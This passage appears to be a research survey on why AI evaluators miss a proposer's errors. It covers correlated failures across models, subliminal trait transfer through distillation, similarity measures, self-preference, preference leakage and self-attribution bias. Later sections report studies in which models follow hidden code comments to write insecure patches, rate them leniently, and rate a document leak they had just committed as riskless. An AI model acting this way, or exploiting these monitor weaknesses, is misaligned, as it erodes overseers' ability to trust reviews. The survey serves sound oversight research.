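A single task may be unusual. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They asked the models to write a program directly, to reason step by step, or to produce an unconventional solution. The problems had precise specifications with one correct behavior, so ambiguity should have had little effect on the results.

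For each pair of programs that solved the same problem imperfectly, the paper compares the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If there are T tests, and the two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of them, the expected overlap is F₁ × F₂/T. The co-failure statistic, Z, is the difference between the observed and expected overlap, divided by the standard deviation that the overlap would have if each program's failures fell on random tests:

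Z = (observed overlap − F₁F₂/T) / √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)))

Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. By chance they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, Z is (3 − 0.9)/0.7, or 3. A Z of 0 means they overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative Z means they tend to fail different tests. The calculation accounts for how often each program fails, so two poor programs do not get a high Z merely for failing a lot.

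On ordinary inputs, Z averaged 2.04, and 65.9% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. Z is the error correlation r across a problem's tests multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests per problem, an average Z of 2.04 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, Z averaged 3.39. Part of that increase is probably an artifact of having about twice as many edge-case tests per problem, because the same correlation gives a higher Z when there are more tests.

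Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much the overlap in failures reduced the benefit of majority voting. They compared the improvement from voting with the improvement the same programs would have achieved if their failures were independent. The average success rate rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five, which was 43% and 44% of the improvement expected from independent failures.

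| What the programs have in common | Three programs: same | Three programs: mixed | Five programs: same | Five programs: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the most difference, and changing the prompt made very little. Programs by the same model could still differ in language and prompt, so the figures of 0.27 and 0.24 already include some variation in both. This suggests that giving the proposer's model a new instruction is unlikely to produce an independent evaluator.

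Which models a designer combines also matters. With programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, voting achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. Some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone. The best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. A designer who knows which model is best may do better using it alone than letting weaker ones outvote it. In 2000, Littlewood and colleagues similarly disputed the claim that several ordinary human-written programs are always a better investment than one good one. In the NASA data, the benefit of voting ranged from about twofold to 64-fold, depending on which sensors had failed.

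Programs that fail different tests may still contain the same mistake. In one contest problem, 34 flawed programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most of the programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. A low Z suggests that voting would help on those tests, but other inputs might cause all the programs that share the mistake to fail at once.

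The twelve models did not include the largest available at the time, and stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models. Newer models might therefore fail more independently. But the contest problems were short and clear, which should have made independence easier to achieve than in most real projects.

### From a second author to an evaluator

All of these experiments compare programs written by different authors. The closest equivalent in a system with a proposer and an evaluator is an evaluator that solves the task itself and rejects any proposal that differs from its own answer. In the students' data, if one randomly chosen program checks another, the checker fails on about 1.8% of the inputs on which the program it checks fails. If failures were independent, the figure would be 0.05%. A safety calculation that assumed independence would be wrong by a factor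 of about 36, but the check would still catch at least 98% of the failures.

For the agents' programs, the block of 16 alone brings the figure to at least 11%. If the proposer's program belongs to the block, an evaluator chosen at random from the other 47 programs has about a one-in-three chance of sharing all of the proposer's failures.

Such an evaluator only needs to disagree, whereas a vote among three programs needs two of them to be correct. Bishop calculates that if each program has a 90% chance of being fault-free, at least two of three will be fault-free 97% of the time, and at least one of two will be 99% of the time. The drawback is that the pair stops whenever either program is wrong. If the proposer and evaluator are equally reliable, about half of the evaluator's rejections will be of correct answers, and someone has to work out which ones.

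These experiments support Eckhardt and Lee's point that separate work does not guarantee independent failure. They do not measure how well AI evaluators review a proposer's work, which is what most evaluators do instead of solving the task again.

Writing programs separately can also expose problems in their shared specification. In a project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, every fault that remained for the final comparison came from omissions or ambiguities in the specification. Bishop reports that two of these faults each appeared in two programs, but five each appeared in only one, because the teams had read the text differently. Comparing the programs' outputs revealed the disagreements. Before any migration runs, a supplier could similarly have two models plan the conversion separately, then ask the clinic what its records mean wherever the plans differ.

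## Why different language models make the same mistakes

In Nogueira and colleagues' experiments, voting helped more when the programs came from different models, but the gain was still less than half of what independent failures would have allowed. Several companies had trained these models, so a shared network cannot be the only reason they failed together.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. Two good models often agree because both are right, so for multiple-choice questions they counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a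 Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of the people who err and the other two attract 15% each, two people answering independently will choose the same wrong option on about 54% of the questions they both get wrong. Part of the 60% agreement may therefore come from the questions. An evaluator that chooses the same wrong answer as the proposer misses the error whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Changing the evaluator's model helps only if the new model avoids that answer.

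The multiple-choice format can also lead models to make the same mistakes. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options for 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for particular answer letters. That pattern depended on one very small model, so it probably matters little for strong models.

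Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to agreement when the others are held fixed. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture (the network design a developer starts from) added 7.6. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Agreement is already high between apparently unrelated models, and sharing a company or architecture adds a little more.

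### Shared parameters and shared text

The most direct cause of shared errors between two models is a common base model, even if different companies did the further training. On Helm, a Llama 3.2 model that accepts images and a text-only Llama 3.1 model gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The Llama 3.2 model is apparently built on a relative of the Llama 3.1 model.

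Further training can also make such models less alike. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested the component-sharing hypothesis that decision-makers who share data or models will turn down the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, another term for a base model, had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model.

Companies that train their own base models still draw on much of the same public text. A misconception that many web pages repeat can reach every model, and all the models may lack a fact that few pages mention. If most text about databases writes dates with the month first, models from five companies may all misread the dates of a clinic that writes the day first.

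In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.591. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models of the same family than between other models. These results are some evidence that the errors came from text that all the models had learned from, but the questions themselves or a faulty answer key could also be responsible. Dropping the 5.5% of items with doubtful answers changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, which largely rules out the answer key. The paper cannot separate the effect of shared text from that of awkward questions.

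### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), a method called distillation. If the teacher's outputs treat 03/04 as 4 March, the student learns to do the same. Filtering out visibly wrong examples should help, but the student can also pick up some of the teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them.

Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed any reference to owls, and trained a student made from the same model on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). That paper also found that preferences can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, where keyword and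 accuracy checks could not detect them.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started training from different random parameters, which would largely protect a system with two separately trained models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the runs in which the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely produce this in more than about 6% of runs.

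| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

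Traits passed between models with nothing obvious in common, but far more weakly than between copies of one model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because a trait corresponds partly to a direction in a model's internal activity, and some components of that direction are specific to the model.

The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a form of further training that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they updated all the parameters, and it usually weakened or vanished when the student's instructions at test time differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while updating all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million. Both papers studied harmless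 preferences, mostly for animals, though Cloud and colleagues also found that harmful behavior could pass from teacher to student through filtered data. These studies show how a bias could spread between vendors, but they don't measure how much of the overlap in commercial models' errors comes from distillation.

### Preference training and similar answers

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to give answers that human raters, or models used in their place, rate highly. If raters at two companies reward plans that look complete and confident, both companies' models may learn to write such plans and to approve them when used as evaluators.

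*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) followed two open training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, stage by stage. Preference training made the models' answers more similar in overall meaning, sentence-by-sentence content and vocabulary. It made some aspects of form more similar and others less similar.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that different models give similar answers. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. To score how alike two answers were, they used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Different models' answers had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. Asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words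 "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and contamination with model-written text may explain the similarity, but they could not test either explanation because companies keep their training details private.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. They took pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20% to 32% still had similarity scores above 0.8, the original study's main threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for the shared request. Neither team collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues did confirm that models favor the same idea, since about 80% of the 750 metaphors they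 examined compared time to a river.

Even strong similarity between two models' answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor, is little evidence that they make the same mistakes, because these prompts have no wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether the two are connected in 38 models. They scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning averaged 0.141, and pairs whose answers were furthest apart averaged 0.139. Choosing an evaluator because it writes differently from the proposer may therefore not reduce the mistakes they share.

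### Convergence of internal representations

A language model turns each input into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and computes its output from them. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, whatever their design or training data. Convergence could cause shared errors if the common representation doesn't clearly separate inputs that models need to treat differently. For example, two models that represent day-first and month-first dates in nearly the same way will both struggle to tell them apart.

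The hypothesis has survived only in a weaker form. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers, from which researchers report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which image went with which caption, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced.

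Across 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall geometry. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a local measure, which checks whether two models give an item the same nearest neighbors. So more capable models increasingly agree on which items belong close together, but not on how far apart items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the global and local measures also differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

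It is still a conjecture that similar representations lead models to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest that this might explain their results, but Gröger and colleagues compared text models with image and video models and did not study mistakes. Two models may also agree on which things are alike because both are right.

### Why raw agreement misleads

How often two models give the same answer depends mostly on their accuracy, so it is a poor test of whether they are too alike for one to oversee the other. If their errors are independent, two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions, while two that are each right half the time may agree on as few as 25%.

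An earlier measure, error consistency, corrects for accuracy but treats two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities as well as their final choices. Probabilities matter because a model that gives two options 49% and 51% is very similar to one that gives them 51% and 49%, although their top choices differ.

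The calculation starts with the observed agreement, which is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. For each question, this is the sum, over all options, of the product of the two models' probabilities for that option. These sums are then averaged over the questions. If only final answers are available, each model's chosen option gets a probability of 1.

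Next comes the agreement expected by chance. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct answer, and let n be the number of options. Independent models would both be right with probability a₁a₂. They would both be wrong with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and if they spread their errors evenly, they would then match one time in n − 1:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

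CAPA is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and give the same answer 79% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, so their CAPA is about 0.4. Two models that are each right half the time have the same CAPA if they agree on only 60% of questions, because their chance agreement is about 0.33.

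Tieman and Markou object that CAPA counts agreement on correct answers, whereas a safety check depends on what happens when a model fails. The objection is weaker than it seems, because if two models of given accuracies are both right more often than chance predicts, they must also both be wrong more often than chance predicts. A more serious weakness is CAPA's assumption that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, because one tempting wrong answer can raise the score of every pair of models. Tieman and Markou's own measure uses the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. Neither measure gives the rate at which an evaluator misses a particular proposer's defects.

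### Evaluators that share the errors they judge

Kim and colleagues showed what shared errors do to an evaluation by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The evaluator then marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, which distorts the measured accuracy in two opposite ways:

inflation = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(the model is right and the evaluator is wrong)

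Suppose an evaluator accepts a model's answer when it matches its own. The evaluator is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model on 60. Both are wrong on 15, and on nine of those they give the same wrong answer. On five others, the model is right and the evaluator is wrong. The evaluator therefore accepts 55 correct answers and nine wrong ones, so the model's measured accuracy is 64%, four points too high. More importantly for safety, the evaluator accepts nine of the model's 40 wrong answers, a miss rate of 22.5%. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, it would accept fewer than three wrong answers on average.

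In the Helm data, every evaluator inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family. It also scored stronger models too low, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly itself.

Goel and colleagues tested evaluators in a more common role by having nine models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its CAPA with each evaluator. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

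Across the nine evaluators, the correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the evaluator averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because accurate models earn higher marks and also resemble accurate evaluators. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each evaluator was between 0.35 and 0.65. Favoritism toward similar models therefore extends beyond models' better-known preference for their own outputs, and using a different model as the evaluator does not necessarily remove it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of shared mistakes from the effect of similar style.

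Seeing the proposer's answer can make an evaluator more likely to repeat the proposer's mistake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes a model that receives an answer from another source and may adopt it. The more probability the model already gives a wrong answer relative to the right one, the more likely it is to adopt that wrong answer. If two sources have the same error rate, the one whose errors match the model's own tendencies therefore misleads it more often. For example, an evaluator already inclined to misread 03/04 as 4 March is more likely to accept a plan that makes the same mistake.

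Differences between models can also help when one supervises another's training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller, less capable ones that had already specialized in the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gain was larger where the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap.

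Some of the improvement came from knowledge that only the small model had, so a weaker supervisor can help if its knowledge differs from the large model's. For comparison, Goel and colleagues trained a copy of each large model on the true answers. Of the test questions that this copy got wrong and the small model got right, the large model supervised by the small one answered 42.2% correctly.

### More accurate models and current measurements

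Kim and colleagues found that agreement on errors rises with accuracy, and Goel and colleagues found the same using the similarity measure CAPA. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers, so that copying within a company would not affect the result. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with similar training after pretraining playing a part.

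Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models' failures were less correlated. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions. If two models err independently on 40% of the remaining questions, they both fail on about 16% of them, and the faulty items add little to their shared errors. If they each err on only 3%, they both fail on about 0.1%, so nearly all their apparent shared errors are questions that both answered correctly. A benchmark can therefore make good models look more alike than they are. This is less likely in programming tests that precisely specify one behavior.

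Current models still make many of the same mistakes. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on classifying passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of those passages were the same. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only two or three. If either model had checked the other by classifying the passages itself, it would have been wrong on 77% of the passages the other got wrong, though not necessarily with the same wrong label. *FinGREAT* does not establish whether the overlap comes from the training data, the models or ambiguous passages. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models, so for nearly every error, at least one other model had the right answer.

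Other measurements from 2026 are high but should be interpreted with caution. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models guessed how strongly each factor in a dataset would affect an outcome. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.957, but over only 34 guesses. Part of the overlap arose because both models tended to give a factor's overall association with the outcome when they were asked for its effect with the other factors held fixed.

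*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. An unexpected event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, however each forecast was made, so the 0.77 does not reflect shared training alone.

### What a different vendor's name guarantees

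Buying models from different vendors does not guarantee that the models have different parameters. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A buyer who paired them as proposer and evaluator would have had almost no protection against those errors.

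Using a different vendor helps on average, but only by a few percentage points in Kim and colleagues' data. The benefit can also disappear when many models are in use. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but the 20 evaluators clearly did not judge them independently.

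A different architecture or prompt may not help either. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture, for example to Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that prompting can make open-ended answers more varied, but in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, a new style of prompt did little to reduce the overlap in failures.

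Tieman and Markou found a more promising signal in the patterns of the text itself. They compressed two models' answers, x and y, separately and together, as a program does when it makes a zip file. With C for the compressed size, the distance between the answers is:

distance = (C(x and y together) − smaller of C(x), C(y)) / larger of C(x), C(y)

If the two answers share many sequences, compressing them together saves space and the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that depends only on how often each character occurs. Model pairs with the smallest remaining distance scored 0.167 for shared wrong answers, and pairs with the largest scored 0.086. The relationship was modest, but it held on all ten benchmarks after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Even the most distant pairs failed together more than would be expected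 by chance. Nobody has yet shown that using this distance to choose models makes a system safer.

Training models on specialized data should reduce the correlation between their errors, since sharing training data reliably increased it in *Picking on the Same Person*. But there is little direct evidence for language models, and specializing a model changes only part of what it learned in pretraining. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that different models can be equally accurate, but that standard training often fails to produce them unless developers aim for diversity. Its method directly targets the joint error of accurate models.

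If the clinic uses a second vendor's model, one further trained on several hundred day-first databases would be a better choice than a general one. Checking the trial conversion against the printed diary is better still, because the diary's dates come from the clinic's own records and do not depend on how any model learned to read them.

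## When the evaluator is the same model as the proposer

Many designers give both roles to one model, often because it is the best model they have. Such an evaluator can approve bad plans for three reasons, and each has a different remedy.

The model may be unable to detect the defect, as with the clinic's dates. It will then accept the plan no matter who wrote it, and only new information or a more capable evaluator will help.

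The model may also favor text that resembles its own, which researchers call self-preference. It would then score a bad plan with its usual structure and phrasing higher than an equally bad plan from another model. Using a different model as the evaluator can remove this advantage.

Finally, the model may have self-attribution bias, meaning it is lenient toward an action that the conversation presents as the model's own. It might reject the same action in a new conversation, so evaluating the action there may be enough to avoid this bias.

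Researchers can tell these effects apart by changing one thing at a time. To test for self-preference, they give the evaluator its own bad answer and another model's equally bad answer to the same question. To test for self-attribution bias, they show it the same plan in two different conversations. If the evaluator approves the defect in every version, the most likely explanation is that it cannot detect the defect.

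### Self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, one of which was its own, and all three favored their own. GPT-4 could also tell its summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the better the models recognized them, the more they favored them. This suggests that models favor their summaries because they recognize them, although the researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not prove it.

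There is a simpler explanation for much of this. A model that cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will sometimes vote for its own bad answer, but it would do the same for anyone else's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which a model's answer was worse than a reference answer and recorded how likely the model was to vote for its own answer anyway. They then substituted another model's answer that was also worse than the reference:

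self-preference = P(votes for its own inferior answer) − P(votes for another model's inferior answer)

On one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%. It voted for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 43%, so only the difference of 19 percentage points was self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, correcting for this baseline left only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods. The effect reversed in the summarization task, where GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models, although this result rests on only 163 summaries. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference after the correction. Most of the models tested are now old.

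The control changes the explanation for the misses but not how often they occur. Qwen2.5-72B still votes for its own wrong answers 62% of the time. It would make most of those mistakes even if another model had written the answers, so changing the proposer would help only a little. The evaluator needs to become better at the task or get evidence it lacks.

Newer models also favor their own work when the criteria are completely objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models write programs for 177 problems and judge whether each program would pass each of a set of tests. On tests that the programs failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own programs as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because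 it made few mistakes about other models' programs, and 97% of its verdicts were right overall.

A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder for anyone to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve models judged them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest.

Even this control does not separate self-preference from inability. When GPT-5 reviews its own failing programs, it may overlook the mistakes it made when writing them, while the other eleven models find them easy to see. The 20-fold ratio probably includes both effects.

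On an instruction-following test, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when a model compared its output directly with another model's than when it checked one output against a list of criteria. If the clinic's evaluator has to choose between plans from several models, scoring each plan separately should therefore reduce its bias toward its own plan.

### Preference leakage

An evaluator may also favor a different model that was trained on its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*. It can also arise when the evaluator is only related to the model that wrote the training data, either because one was built from the other or because both belong to the same family.

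"Preference Leakage" collected answers to the same 30,000 prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. It trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then used the large models to judge contests between the resulting students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students in a contest, each judged by its own teacher.

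The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with the other. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero with both. A low score can mean that neither judge is biased or that they share preferences. A high score also doesn't show which judge is right, since Li and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with in this experiment. They also found that leakage increased with the share of training data that came from the related model.

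Suppose a clinic supplier trains a small, cheap proposer on a large model's plans and then uses the large model as the evaluator. The two models have different parameters and may come from different companies, but the proposer can still learn the large model's format and wording, which the large model may then rate more highly.

### Leniency toward a model's own actions

Models sometimes fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the identical error when a user supplies it. Ken Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports that Tsui found an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The error is the same in both cases, so an inability to recognize it cannot explain the difference.

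*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in ten models that rated the correctness or risk of actions. In the baseline, the user showed the model an action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. In the later-turn version, the action appeared in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating.

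In one experiment, Khullar and colleagues had models write patches (code changes) for real problems in open-source software projects and rate the patches' correctness out of 10. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A perfect evaluator scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

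When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.89 in the same turn it wrote them and 0.92 in a later turn of that conversation. This means GPT-5 ranked a failing patch above a working one about 1% of the time in a new conversation, 11% in the same turn and 8% in a later turn.

The ratings rose mainly for failing patches, so the ratings of failing and working patches now overlap more. Raising the approval threshold would therefore also reject more working patches. If all ratings had risen equally, a developer could have corrected for the leniency by raising the threshold.

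In another experiment, the researchers hid comments in the code telling models to write insecure patches, and kept only the patches that followed these instructions. In one version of this test, the evaluator was five times more likely to approve a patch when it was presented as the evaluator's own work. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

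Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference to its ratings. In new conversations, average ratings usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the patch to the evaluator, attributed it to another model or named no author. Panickssery and colleagues had found a stronger effect in one of their two sets of news articles, where swapping the author labels reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but no clear effect in the other. For patches, at least, deleting the author's name from the prompt affects ratings much less than moving the work to a new conversation.

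Most of the bias also disappeared when the evaluator had not written the work. Khullar and colleagues gave GPT-5's patches to Claude Sonnet 4 in the same-turn and later-turn formats, as if Claude had written them, and the AUROC was 0.99 in both. A developer who tests an evaluator on a fixed set of patches it didn't write would conclude that asking for a review at the end of the conversation is safe. The weakness would appear only in use, when the model reviews patches it has just written. Popov and Strigini's warning about measuring a checker in isolation applies to the review format as well as to the defects.

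The bias did not appear in every combination of model and task, and in one test with simulated computer use, models were lenient even toward actions they had not chosen. The conversations were short, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before giving a rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

The clinic's supplier can avoid most of this problem by copying the plan and the relevant facts into a new conversation. A follow-up question in the same conversation is more convenient, though, and requires less computation because the system can reuse work from the earlier turns.

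### Reviewing in a fresh session

A fresh session does not necessarily help a model find more errors. In *Cross-Context Review* (March 2026, later revised), Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, Claude planted five errors in each, 150 in all. It then reviewed the work three times under each of four conditions.

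The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its findings that match planted errors. A higher score is better.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh session with only the work did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review was not significant. The first version of the paper had reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but Song later excluded one run of same-session reviews. A script used to create that run's result files already contained the wording of 92% of the findings, so they might not have been genuine model output. With that run included, the lead over a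 single review would have been significant.

Fresh sessions made a much clearer difference in Khullar and colleagues' experiment than in Song's, possibly because of the kind of error involved. Khullar's models judged patches that had failed because of the models' own mistakes. Song's reviewer looked for errors that a separate session had inserted, so the writing session had no earlier decision to defend. Song's reviews also differed in language, with the fresh-session reviews in English and the same-session reviews in Korean. The program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors identified in the English reviews.

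### Adding a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reused the 30 pieces of work to test reviewers from other companies. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude matched 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points was significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22).

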